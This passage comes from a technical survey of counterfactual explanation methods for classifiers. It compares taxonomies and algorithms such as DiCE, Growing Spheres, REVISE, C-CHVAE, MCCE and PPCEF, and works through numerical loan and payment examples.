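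*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) groups algorithms by the theory they derive from. It covers only *model-agnostic* algorithms, which are supposed to work with any classifier, and sorts them into seven families. The "instance-centric" family, which has more of the well-known methods than any other, looks for a record close to the original by some distance measure. It differs from the instance-based class of the search-strategy scheme because it includes Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and Growing Spheres as well as FACE. Other families use constraint solvers, genetic algorithms, regression, game theory or stored past cases. C-CHVAE is in the "probabilistic-centric" family.

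Chou and colleagues also concluded that current model-agnostic algorithms have no causal basis, and that the major algorithms deliver "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships". The only exception they know of is a recourse method by Karimi and co-authors, which treats a person's actions as interventions in a causal model. This method and C-CHVAE are both in the probabilistic family, so that family includes both causality-based and dependence-based methods.

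Their conclusion seems right about relations between features but too harsh about the relation between features and decision. Karimi and colleagues point out that a classifier's inputs determine its output, so the inputs can count as causes of the decision. Suppose the classifier would have approved the application if the lender's file had shown an income of £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. A method can establish this causal claim about the classifier by running the classifier on the altered record. The method still lacks causal support for advice about what would happen if the applicant actually sought a raise.

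### Eight methods side by side

The table below classifies eight methods under these schemes and on the two axes. Entries in parentheses are inferred from a scheme's definitions where the scheme doesn't explicitly place the method. MCCE, for example, is newer than three of the four schemes. Entries for the two older surveys follow the 2020 versions. Both surveys have since appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Karimi and colleagues' in 2022 and Verma and colleagues', with three additional authors, in 2024.

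| Method | Solver (Karimi and colleagues) | Data manifold (Verma and colleagues) | Search strategy | Family (Chou and colleagues) | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | gradient-based optimisation | no | optimisation | instance-centric | independence-based, algorithmic |
| DiCE | gradient-based optimisation | no | optimisation | instance-centric | independence-based, algorithmic |
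| Growing Spheres | heuristic | no | heuristic search | instance-centric | independence-based, algorithmic |
| FACE | graph search and heuristic | yes | instance-based | instance-centric | dependence-based, algorithmic |
| DACE | mixed-integer programming | (yes) | optimisation | (constraint-centric) | dependence-based, algorithmic |
| REVISE | gradient-based optimisation | (yes) | optimisation | (probabilistic-centric) | dependence-based, model-based |
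| C-CHVAE | gradient-based optimisation and heuristic | (yes) | optimisation | probabilistic-centric | dependence-based, model-based |
| MCCE | (sampling and selection) | (yes) | instance-based | (probabilistic-centric) | dependence-based, model-based |

The mismatch is clearest in the solver column. Wachter and colleagues' method, DiCE and REVISE have the same entry because all three use gradient-based optimization, but REVISE differs from the other two on both axes.

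For these eight methods, the data-manifold column agrees exactly with the first axis. The probabilistic-centric family agrees exactly with the second, although two of its three members here were placed in it by inference. This second match would not hold in a longer table that included PRINCE, which Chou and colleagues also count as probabilistic-centric. PRINCE explains a recommendation by finding a small set of the user's past actions without which the system would have recommended something else. It finds them by scoring links in a network of users and items, not by estimating which records are likely.

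### Groupings in papers from 2026

Papers that introduce new methods usually use only a few classes to position their own work, and they divide the methods differently. In the CounterFlowNet paper, Furman and colleagues contrast optimisation-based frameworks, among which they discuss DiCE, FACE and REVISE, with generative approaches such as C-CHVAE. They mention MCCE separately, as another notable approach. This puts REVISE and C-CHVAE in different classes, although both search the codes of a variational autoencoder.

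Their reason is that generative methods amortise the work. The distinction is useful to anyone who has to explain thousands of decisions a day, but C-CHVAE is a doubtful example because it still runs a new search for each applicant. Karimi and colleagues also list it among methods that learn a mapping from factual to counterfactual, but Verma and colleagues credit only one method with amortised inference, and it is not C-CHVAE.

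*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods into three classes: optimisation-based, generative and symbolic. It places Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE in the first class and C-CHVAE in the second. Symbolic methods, including PACE itself, use logical rules to define which changes are allowed. In PACE, a solver lists the changes that satisfy the rules, starting with changes to a single feature, and the classifier then checks whether any of them alters the decision.

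In their case study, the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The rules fix age and sex, let education move only to a neighbouring level, allow only listed changes of occupation and let working hours change only in bounded steps. DiCE found a valid counterfactual for 74.2 per cent of 1,000 test cases, but only 4.2 per cent of its explanations satisfied the rules, compared with all of PACE's. Since PACE enforces the same rules that Iakovets and colleagues use to measure plausibility, its perfect score confirms that the search works as designed, but not that the resulting combinations are common among real people.

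Each rule in the case study concerns a single feature, so PACE changed features independently there. It also fitted no model of the data. On the two axes it therefore belongs with DiCE, although the three-way grouping separates them. The framework also permits rules under which a change in one feature requires a change in another, and with such a rule PACE would respect dependence. Shuffling the columns of the data would not reveal this, because the rule comes from an expert and does not depend on the data.

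### Sorting explanations by axioms

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sorts methods by the properties their explanations are guaranteed to have, regardless of how the methods work. It defines nine axioms, or formal properties, that a method might satisfy for every classifier and every record. It proves that no method can satisfy certain combinations of axioms, and identifies the kind of explanation produced by each of several compatible combinations.

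Four of the axioms are enough to show the problem:

- **Success**: the method always returns at least one explanation.
- **Novelty**: an explanation contains only values that the person's record does not already have.
- **Strong validity**: every record with the values in the explanation gets a different decision, whatever its other values are.
- **Equivalence**: people who receive the same decision receive the same explanations.

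No method can satisfy success, novelty and strong validity together. Suppose a shop's classifier flags a payment when the card and the delivery address are from different countries, and the only countries are Britain and France. It flags a payment with a British card and a French address. The only new values are a French card and a British address. A British address would help if the card stayed British, but the classifier also flags a French card with a British address. Neither new value guarantees acceptance, alone or combined with the other. The method must therefore return nothing, include a value that the payment already has ("a British card *and* a British address"), or give an explanation that works only if everything else stays the same.

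The shop example also shows why success, novelty and equivalence conflict once a further axiom rules out empty explanations. The two kinds of flagged payment have all four values between them, so no value is new to both, and they cannot share an explanation that contains only new values. A method therefore cannot guarantee everyone a non-empty explanation that contains only changes and is the same for everyone with that decision. Amgoud and Cooper list seven incompatible sets of axioms in all.

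Nearly all existing methods give up strong validity and satisfy only *weak validity*, which requires that the decision changes when the new values replace the old ones and the rest of the record stays the same. The difference matters when features change together. The two-feature lender would approve the refused applicant at £45,000 if she still had six years in her job. If she got the raise by changing employer, her time in the job would fall to zero, which is 1.5 standard deviations below average. Her score would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the lender would refuse her again. An income of £56,250 would satisfy strong validity, because the lender would approve it even with no time in the job.

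Amgoud and Cooper derive five types of explanation from the axioms. Three are *sufficient reasons*, which are values whose presence would change the decision. The first type guarantees a change for a whole class of decisions and may include values that the person already has. The second gives the same guarantee using only new values, such as the £56,250 income. The third, the *credulous* sufficient reason, guarantees a change only if the rest of the record stays fixed. The other two types are *necessary reasons*, which are parts of the current record where any change would change the decision. One applies to a whole class of decisions and the other to a single record.

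They consider necessary reasons closer to what people want, because these reasons are shorter and fewer. But there may be no necessary reason for refusing a loan applicant. Her income of £30,000 is not one, since the lender would also refuse her at £20,000. Her time in the job is not one either, nor are the two together.

Amgoud and Cooper's classification helps show how much an explanation guarantees and which kinds of explanation few methods offer, but it does not separate the eight methods in the table. Any altered record that receives the wanted decision, whether (1, 0) or (0.68, 0.63), yields a credulous sufficient reason. Amgoud and Cooper treat plausibility as an additional property for choosing among explanations of the same type, so the methods' differences on both axes fall within one of their five types.

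## Methods that change features independently

Independence-based methods differ in how they search and in how much access to the classifier they need. They give several different answers for the two-feature lender.

### Following the slope of the score

Wachter and colleagues combine validity and cost in a single quantity and minimise it:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's score for the counterfactual, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance from the factual. The weight λ determines how much a missed score counts relative to extra distance. The search starts at a random record and uses gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the total fastest. Wachter and colleagues repeat the search with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. A search can get stuck at a point that is better only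 than its immediate neighbours, so they run it from several random starts and keep the best result.

The two-feature lender shows why λ has to increase. With λ = 10 and squared straight-line distance, the total is

10·(2·x1 + x2 − 2)² + x1² + x2²

and its minimum is at about (0.78, 0.39). The score there is 1.96, so the lender still refuses. The squared error is almost flat near zero, and closing the last of the gap would add more distance than it saves in error. In general the score falls short by 2/(1 + 5λ), which is 0.33 at λ = 1, 0.04 at λ = 10 and 0.004 at λ = 100. Since the gap never closes completely, one has to accept a small miss or aim slightly above the threshold.

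Wachter and colleagues prefer an L1 distance that divides each feature's change by its *median absolute deviation*, the typical gap between a value and the feature's median. The lender's two features have the same deviation, so plain L1 distance gives the same ranking. With λ = 10, the answer is (0.99, 0), and as λ grows it approaches (1, 0), the answer when approval is a hard constraint. Time in job stays at exactly 0 because, once raising income further no longer improves the objective, raising time in job would reduce the λ-weighted prediction term by only half as much as it would increase the distance. Wachter and colleagues choose L1 because it tends to leave features unchanged, and a short explanation is easier to understand.

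The procedure requires the classifier's gradients and treats every feature as a number, so it can assign invalid values to categorical features. In a law school data set that codes race as 0 or 1, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at each value and keeping the closer result. This works for one binary feature, but ten would take 1,024 runs. The basic objective also does not keep immutable features fixed.

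CEM uses the same kind of search with a different distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe its objective as inspired by the *elastic net*, a regression technique that combines an L1 penalty with a squared one. Writing δ1 and δ2 for the changes in the two features, the cost is in outline

β·(|δ1| + |δ2|) + δ1² + δ2²

If approval is a hard constraint, the change with the lowest penalty in the lender example has δ1 = 0.8 + β/10, up to a maximum of 1. The change is (0.8, 0.4) at β = 0, (0.9, 0.2) at β = 1, and (1, 0) at any β of 2 or more. Raising β moves the solution along the approval boundary, away from the most probable approved point at (0.68, 0.63). CEM also needs gradients, and the version in CARLA does not support categorical or immutable features.

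### Several counterfactuals at once

One counterfactual may be useless to a particular applicant, who might find it easier to stay in her job than to get a raise. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed DiCE to search for k counterfactuals c1, …, ck together. It minimises

(1/k)·Σ loss(f(ci)) + (λ1/k)·Σ dist(ci, x) − λ2·det(K)

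The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with an entry 1/(1 + dist(ci, cj)) for each pair of counterfactuals, and its determinant is 0 if any two are identical. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². With plain L1 distance, the determinant is 0.61 for the pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4), and 0.94 for the pair (1, 0) and (0, 2). With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 1, the second pair has the better total even though (0, 2) is much farther from the applicant.

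Making counterfactuals more diverse can also make them less plausible. The lender's approval boundary slopes downwards, so two counterfactuals on it can only move apart if one gains income and loses time in job while the other does the reverse. Among real applicants, the two features rise together. Moving the counterfactuals apart therefore tends to push them out of the region where real applicants lie, one on each side.

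DiCE also measures validity differently. Its *hinge loss* falls to zero once the classifier's raw output passes the threshold by a fixed margin, and stays there. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because a loss that keeps rewarding higher scores leads to needlessly large changes. The margin can still make the change larger than necessary. If the lender's raw output is the score minus 2, the loss reaches zero at a score of 3, and a single counterfactual under L1 distance is (1.5, 0). The applicant is told she needs £52,500, when £45,000 would have been enough.

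DiCE gives each category of a categorical feature a number between 0 and 1, penalises sets of numbers that do not add up to 1, and finally picks the category with the largest number. It counts any change of category as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing this distance on how common each category is, but rejected this because a degree can be common but still hard to get. Users can set a range for each feature or forbid changes to it. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features where the decision stays favourable.

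The original DiCE needs gradients, but the name now covers several algorithms. *GLANCE* (2024) used the DiCE library's random search, which changes features at random and tests the result. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) used the library's genetic algorithm, which did much better in preliminary runs than random search or a third option that looks up points in the training data. If that lookup returns whole training records, it is dependence-based, like FACE. DiCE remains a standard baseline, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which describes the gradient-based objective. Two papers' results for "DiCE" may come from different algorithms, which is worth checking before comparing them.

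### Searching without gradients

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, had in mind a user such as a physician with a diagnostic tool, who can see neither the classifier's internals nor the data behind it. Their method, Growing Spheres, needs only the classifier's decisions on the records it submits. It has two stages:

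1. Draw random records from a small ball around the factual. If the classifier approves any of them, halve the radius and draw again, until it approves none. Then draw from one thin shell after another, moving outwards, until the classifier approves a record. Keep the closest one.
2. Undo the changes in that record one at a time, smallest first, and stop before the decision reverts.

The method is meant to minimize the straight-line distance plus a penalty γ for each changed feature. For the two-feature lender, the first stage ends near (0.8, 0.4). The second stage tries to undo the change in time in job, but (0.8, 0) scores only 1.6, so the method returns (0.8, 0.4). With γ = 1, the value Laugel and colleagues used, the total for this point is 0.89 + 2 = 2.89. The total for (1, 0) would be only 1 + 1 = 2, but neither stage tests that point. The method can therefore fail to find the point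 with the lowest total, even with two features and a linear classifier.

Growing Spheres keeps explanations short by changing few features. Laugel and colleagues applied it to a classifier that uses 58 features to predict whether readers will share a news article widely, and the explanation for one article changed just two of them. The version in CARLA draws binary features at random as 0 or 1 and keeps immutable features fixed.

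A *genetic algorithm* also needs only the classifier's outputs. It scores a population of altered records for validity and closeness, then produces new candidates by combining the values of good ones (crossover) and changing some values at random (mutation). It repeats this for many generations. Categorical features are easy to handle because a mutation can replace one category with another. The algorithm can also leave immutable features unchanged. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) call evolutionary methods the most popular choice for categorical features, but note that these methods can't guarantee the best answer.

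Crossover can break up plausible combinations of feature values. Suppose the population contains two ordinary applicants, (1.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.1). Taking income from the first and time in job from the second gives (1.1, 0.1), which the lender approves with a score of 2.3. This record is closer to the applicant than its approved parent, (1.1, 0.9), with an L1 distance of 1.2 compared with 2.0. The algorithm will therefore favour it, although its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.9, compared with 1.2 for that parent.

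### Choosing from a list of permitted actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, start from what the person is able to do. For every feature, the user lists the possible changes and their costs. An *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, then selects at most one change per feature:

minimise Σ cjk·vjk, subject to Σ wj·aj ≥ the applicant's shortfall

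The variable vjk is 1 if the person makes change k to feature j and 0 otherwise, and cjk is the cost of that change. aj is the size of the selected change to feature j, and wj is the classifier's weight on that feature. For the two-feature lender, the constraint is 2·a1 + a2 ≥ 2.

The list makes actionability easy to enforce. An immutable feature has no entries. A feature such as having a PhD can have an entry for gaining one but none for losing it, and a logical constraint can ensure that a person belongs to only one category at a time. However, the method needs the classifier's weights and works only for linear classifiers. Approximating another classifier with a linear one, as AR-LIME does, may still produce useful suggestions, but without the guarantee.

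That guarantee means that if the program has a solution, it is the easiest one on the list, and if it has none, the person has no recourse within the listed actions. A search method that finds nothing may have missed a solution. Ustun and colleagues used this guarantee to audit classifiers trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. Some versions left people with no way to get approved because they used a feature recording whether the customer had *ever* defaulted. They suggest replacing it with a feature for recent defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting.

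They also measure cost in percentiles. Raising income by one standard deviation moves the applicant from the 50th to the 84th percentile. One of their costs is the largest percentile shift in any feature. For the two-feature lender, it is smallest at (0.67, 0.67), where both features rise by 25 percentiles. This is almost exactly the most probable approved point, but only by coincidence. If the correlation were −0.8, the method would still return the same point, but its squared Mahalanobis distance would be 4.4 instead of 0.49. Their other cost adds up the shifts on a logarithmic scale, so a given shift counts for more near the top, and this cost is smallest at (1, 0).

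| Method | What it minimises | Access to the classifier | Categorical features | Immutable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | squared miss plus scaled L1 distance | gradients | one run per value | no provision |
| CEM | validity penalty plus L1 and squared distance | gradients | no provision in CARLA | no provision in CARLA |
| DiCE (original) | hinge loss plus distance minus diversity | gradients | one number per category, largest wins | user fixes them |
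| Growing Spheres | straight-line distance plus number of changes | decisions | random 0 or 1 in CARLA | outside the search in CARLA |
| Genetic search | any score for a candidate | decisions or probabilities | mutation swaps categories | exempt from mutation |
| Actionable Recourse | total cost of listed actions | weights of a linear classifier | logical constraints | no listed actions |

### Where the independence comes in

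Most of these cost functions are sums with one term per feature, so a raise adds the same amount to the total whether time in job rises, falls or stays the same. None of the six methods has a term that links the features, as the Mahalanobis distance does. DiCE's diversity term only compares the counterfactuals with one another.

Some of the methods use median absolute deviations or percentiles calculated from real records, but they calculate them one column at a time, so shuffling the values within each column would leave these statistics unchanged. The largest percentile shift isn't a sum across features, but it also depends on each column separately.

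The classifier also doesn't show which feature values occur together. It may well contain interactions, such as a rule that income counts for more after five years in a job, but such a rule describes how the classifier scores a combination of values. A method can satisfy the rule without any information about whether anyone has that combination.

### What limits and rules can repair

Range limits prevent individual features from taking impossible values. For example, Wachter and colleagues keep each feature within its range in the training data when they explain a diabetes classifier. A limit can also reflect a person's circumstances. If the refused applicant can raise her income by at most 0.9 standard deviations, the counterfactual with the smallest L1 distance moves to (0.9, 0.2).

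Hand-written rules can also link features. Mothilal and colleagues let users state that one feature affects another. Their method then discards counterfactuals that change the cause without changing the effect. They tried two rules on census data: a person who gains a degree must also get older, and nobody can lose a degree. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education broke one of these rules, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had advanced degrees, up to half of the counterfactuals suggested a lower one.

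A rule about direction doesn't set a minimum size for the linked change. Suppose the lender requires time in job to rise whenever income does. This excludes (1, 0) but allows (0.99, 0.02), a raise of £14,850 after one more month in the job. A stricter rule could require time in job to rise by at least 0.8 units for every unit of income. The smallest change that gets approved would then be about (0.71, 0.57), which is close to the most probable approved point. But whoever writes this rule must already know the correlation.

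The number of rules is also a problem. One of the data sets in the DiCE experiments has 20 features, which gives 190 pairs to consider before any rule that involves three features. Filtering after the search can also leave an applicant with no counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient. Rules seem much more useful for excluding the few combinations that are plainly impossible than for handling the many that are only rare.

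### What these methods are good for

These methods have the practical advantage of needing little data. Growing Spheres needs only the person's own record and a sensible scale for each feature. The method of Wachter and colleagues also needs one measure of spread per feature. An outside auditor can often meet these requirements without access to customer records.

They can also expose faults in the classifier. Laugel and colleagues say they want to understand the classifier, "not the reality it is approximating", and accept that some of the records they generate may be absurd. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the predicted grade depended on race. Students can't use this as advice, but it is valuable evidence of possible discrimination. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged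 doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A method that stays close to typical records could miss faults that appear only in unusual ones.

Exact methods can extend such an audit to a whole population. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit classifier on people of all ages and another only on people 35 and older. Among young adults, the median person needed to shift some feature by at least 14 percentiles to get a favorable prediction from the first classifier, and by at least 66 to get one from the second. An inexact search would make this comparison harder to interpret, because a large shift might only mean that the search had missed a smaller one.

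### When the cheapest counterfactual is within reach

The difficulty of finding the closest counterfactual depends mainly on the classifier. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, most of which assume yes/no features. The problem is easy for single decision trees, linear classifiers, and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the score. With a linear classifier, for instance, if all changes count equally toward the distance, one can make the most helpful changes first until the score clears the threshold. For ordinary neural networks and ensembles of trees, the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most experts believe none exists.

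Even a roughly optimal answer is hard to find in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues studied the weighted objective of Wachter and colleagues for yes/no inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of this objective within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, either for neural networks with a single hidden layer or for averages of decision trees. They showed that such an algorithm could also quickly solve a standard logic puzzle.

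These results concern the worst case, and practical classifiers may be much easier. The difficulty is largely unknown for continuous features such as income, so it is unclear how far the answers of gradient-based methods are from the best. Finding the fewest changes for a linear classifier is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the result must also pass a plausibility check, at least when that check is a neural network.

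Exact methods have made most progress on tree ensembles, which are among the most widely used classifiers for tabular data. Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe several in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. OCEAN encodes a record's path through every tree as an integer program. MACE translates the classifier into logical formulas and repeatedly uses a solver to check whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, narrowing the distance each time. *Constraint programming*, which searches by ruling out values that cannot satisfy the constraints, appears to be the most versatile of the newer encodings.

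Vidal and Ferry call OCEAN's cost a Mahalanobis distance, but the formula they give is a weighted sum of squared changes with no term that combines features. With that cost alone, OCEAN is independence-based. Adding its optional plausibility constraint, which uses an *isolation forest* to score how unusual a whole record is, would make it dependence-based.

Khouna and colleagues compared OCEAN with their own exact method, which indexes the classifier's regions in advance, on five data sets with forests of 100 trees. OCEAN took between ten minutes and twelve hours to produce 1,000 optimal counterfactuals. Their method took at most 45 seconds, after preparation that took from under a second to about nine minutes. A gradient-free version of DiCE failed on 1 to 17 per cent of cases, and on one data set its valid counterfactuals were on average 4.8 times as far from the original input as the optimal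 ones. For forests of this size, there is little reason to accept an approximate answer if the classifier's trees are available. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, and preparation remains the bottleneck for larger forests.

The closest counterfactual may not be the most desirable one. Khouna and colleagues also tested LIRE, which considers only regions of the classifier that contain training records. Its counterfactuals were on average 1.1 to 3.4 times as far away as the closest possible ones, depending on the data set, which Khouna and colleagues count as a loss of quality. Some of that extra distance may be needed to reach regions where there are real people.

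## Methods that fit a model of the data

Some model-based methods search the latent codes of their fitted model of the data, while others draw many records from the model and keep the best one. A third group either includes the model's probabilities in the objective or trains a network that produces counterfactuals directly.

### Searching among the codes of an autoencoder

REVISE, C-CHVAE, CLUE and CRUDS all use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder gives each record x a small cloud of possible codes, q(z | x), and its decoder gives each code z a distribution over records, p(x | z). As Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, set out, training maximises

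E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is an average over the codes in the record's cloud, and is high when the decoder can rebuild the record from them. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from a standard bell curve, p(z). Penalising this divergence keeps the codes close together, so that a code between two seen in training should still decode to a sensible record. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), the log of the record's probability under the model, so a VAE can produce likely records but doesn't give the exact probability of a given record.

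Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE. It encodes the refused record and takes gradient steps on the code until the classifier approves the decoded record. The steps reduce

loss(f(g(z)), approved) + λ·c(x, g(z))

where g is the decoder and c is the distance between the factual and the decoded record. REVISE therefore needs a classifier with gradients.

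C-CHVAE needs only the classifier's decisions. It draws random codes near the applicant's own, decodes them, submits the results to the classifier, and widens the search until one is approved. It measures distance between codes, so users don't have to define a distance between, say, two occupations. The decoder takes the immutable features as input and generates only the others, so it can learn, for example, what savings are usual at a given age. It also uses a type of distribution suited to each feature, such as one for counts and another for categories.

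*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (2022) describes CLUE as searching instead for records whose classification is less uncertain, with uncertainty measured by entropy. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives approval a probability of one half, and falls towards zero as that probability approaches either zero or one. Lowering entropy alone could therefore take a clearly refused applicant further from approval. CRUDS, short for "counterfactual recourse using disentangled subspaces", divides the code into parts so that the search can change only those relevant to the decision.

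### What a short code leaves out

For the two-feature lender, the decoder with a single code, g(z) = (z, z), gave the counterfactual (0.67, 0.67), an income of £40,000 after eight years and eight months in the job. If an encoder averages the two features, the refused applicant's code is 0. REVISE starts from that code and raises it to about 0.67. If C-CHVAE widens its search from the same code in steps of 0.1, it finds no counterfactual up to 0.6 and then finds a code between 0.67 and 0.7.

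However, this decoder can only produce people whose income and time in job are equally far above or below average. Suppose another applicant earns £45,000 and has just started her job. She is at (1, −1.5), with a score of 0.5. Her code is −0.25, which decodes to someone who earns £26,250 after five years in the job. The search starts from that person and again ends at (0.67, 0.67). If she followed this as advice, she would take a £5,000 pay cut and stay for more than eight years, although six years at her current salary would be enough.

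Some applicants would get a counterfactual before the search even started. A person at (0.3, 1.2) has a score of 1.8, so the lender refuses her. Her code is 0.75, which decodes to (0.75, 0.75), a record with a score of 2.25. The decision changes only because the autoencoder rebuilt her record inaccurately.

Real autoencoders have longer codes, but their reconstructions also lose detail. Redelmeier and colleagues ran REVISE and C-CHVAE with eight codes, and C-CHVAE changed nearly all 22 changeable features of applicants for home-equity credit. In Joshi and colleagues' test on credit card customers, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. The median stayed at nine when they raised λ, the weight on the distance penalty, from 0.00001 to 10. This suggests that the extra changes came from the decoder and that a heavier penalty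 would not remove them.

The decoded values can also contradict each other. For one customer, REVISE lowered the highest bill of the past six months to 1,549 but raised the most recent bill to 2,060. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest searching over the record itself with explicit constraints. A version of REVISE for a linear classifier gave the same customer 1.76 overdue payments. But the integer program's sparse answer was hardly more realistic, because it raised her latest payment from 80 to 6,010 when her latest bill was 2,050.

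Categorical features are a further problem because a decoder's output is continuous. REVISE and C-CHVAE round it to a category after each step, and *TABCF* (2024) reports that this biases which types of feature they change. A small step in the latent code may change an income slightly but leave an occupation unchanged, because rounding cancels the change.

A search may also fail to find a counterfactual. In Redelmeier and colleagues' tests on the home-equity data, CLUE found counterfactuals for 99 of 1,000 people, CRUDS for 592 and REVISE for 926. In the tests reported in *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025), REVISE reached the wanted decision in only 23 per cent of cases on a bank marketing data set and 17 per cent on a credit default data set. C-CHVAE has particular difficulty when immutable and changeable features are strongly related, according to *Simple Steps to Success*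 (2023). This is probably because, if age almost determines savings, changing the code barely changes the decoded savings, so no nearby code leads to approval.

Fitting a model of the data doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual's values are possible. In one of Redelmeier and colleagues' examples, CLUE's counterfactual for a 20-year-old had an age of 11 and a negative capital loss.

### Drawing records and filtering them

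MCCE has no latent code. It models the changeable features one at a time, each given the immutable features, the decision and the features it has already modelled. For the woman whom the bank refused in the first example, this means

p(salary, default | age, sex, approved) = p(salary | age, sex, approved) × p(default | age, sex, approved, salary)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution. It gives q factors for q changeable features. Each factor describes a single feature, which is much easier to estimate than all q features together. MCCE then works in three steps.

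1. **Model.** It fits a decision tree for each changeable feature. The tree for salary splits past customers by age, sex and the classifier's decision into small groups of similar people.
2. **Sample.** It copies the woman's age and sex, sets the decision to "approved", follows the tree to the matching group and picks one of that group's salaries at random. It then uses this salary in the tree for defaults. Redelmeier and colleagues usually repeat this 1,000 times per person.
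3. **Filter.** It discards rows that the classifier refuses, keeps those with the fewest changed features, and returns the one with the smallest *Gower distance*.

The Gower distance is an average over all features. A numerical feature contributes its change divided by its range, and a categorical feature contributes 1 if it changes and 0 otherwise. Suppose salaries span $200,000, and the bank lends to women like her from $80,000 if they defaulted last year and from $72,000 if they did not. Five sampled rows might look like this:

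| Age | Sex | Salary | Defaulted last year | Classifier | Features changed | Gower distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | F | $97,000 | no | approves | 2 | 0.286 |
| 36 | F | $70,000 | no | refuses | – | – |
| 36 | F | $74,000 | no | approves | 2 | 0.258 |
| 36 | F | $88,000 | yes | approves | 1 | 0.025 |
| 36 | F | $83,000 | yes | approves | 1 | 0.019 |

MCCE returns the last row. The income in that row is $3,000 higher than necessary because no sampled row was closer to $80,000. A larger sample would usually narrow the gap. The Gower distance penalises categorical changes heavily, so clearing the default adds as much to the distance as a $200,000 raise.

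One row was refused even though MCCE sampled with the decision set to "approved", because the trees only approximate the classifier. Conditioning on the decision still greatly reduces the number of samples needed. On census data, about 86 per cent of the rows were valid and distinct, compared with about 25 per cent when Redelmeier and colleagues left the decision out of the model. Conditioning on the decision, 50 samples per person were enough to find a counterfactual for all 1,000 people in the test, whereas the model without the decision found none for 26 people after 1,000 samples each and needed 5,000 to find one for everyone.

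Trees suit tabular data because they handle categories with many values, such as the 41 countries in the census data. MCCE works with any type of classifier and leaves immutable features unchanged. Every sampled value belongs to some real customer, but the combination is usually new. At most 1.1 per cent of the counterfactuals were copies of a training record. The sampled rows still differ detectably from real ones, since classifiers trained to tell them apart were right 56 to 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Redelmeier and colleagues modelled the features in column order, and suggest that starting with the most correlated ones might improve the fit.

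The filter can undo some of the plausibility the model provides, because it chooses among the sampled rows only by how few features change and how small the changes are. Suppose the two-feature lender records time in job in whole years. Among 1,000 sampled approved applicants, about 20 would have exactly six years in the job, like the refused applicant, and the lowest-paid of them would earn barely more than £45,000. MCCE would therefore return almost exactly (1, 0), the same answer as many independence-based methods. Removing the preference for few changes would make little difference, since (1, 0) also has the smallest L1 distance.

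At a correlation of 0.99, almost nobody with six years in the job would have that income, so MCCE would have to change both features. MCCE rules out combinations that almost never occur, but it does not favour common combinations over unusual ones. With larger samples, it finds counterfactuals with lower cost. When Redelmeier and colleagues raised the number of samples from 10 to 25,000, the average number of changed features fell from 4.0 to 2.4 and the L1 cost from 1.59 to 0.41.

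### Putting a density into the objective

PPCEF gives direct control over how unusual a counterfactual may be. As *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* describes, it minimises

d(x, x′) + λ·[max(0.5 + ε − P(wanted | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | wanted), 0)]

The first penalty is zero when the classifier gives the wanted decision by at least a small margin ε. The second is zero when the density of x′ among records of the wanted class is at least δ, a threshold based on the median density of the training data. With a large λ (the experiments used 100), the method looks for the closest record that meets both conditions.

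The density comes from a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible steps that turns a code into a record. The two-feature lender example used a simple one, g(z1, z2) = (z1, 0.8·z1 + 0.6·z2). Its inverse is z1 = x1 and z2 = (x2 − 0.8·x1)/0.6. The density of a record is the bell-curve density of its code divided by the factor by which g scales areas, here 0.6. The record (1, 0) has the code (1, −1.33) and a density of 0.066, while the most probable approved record has a density of 0.208. A real flow uses neural networks to bend the space as well as stretch it, but the calculation is the same. Because this calculation is exact, training can maximise the probability of the data itself, whereas a VAE maximises a lower bound on it.

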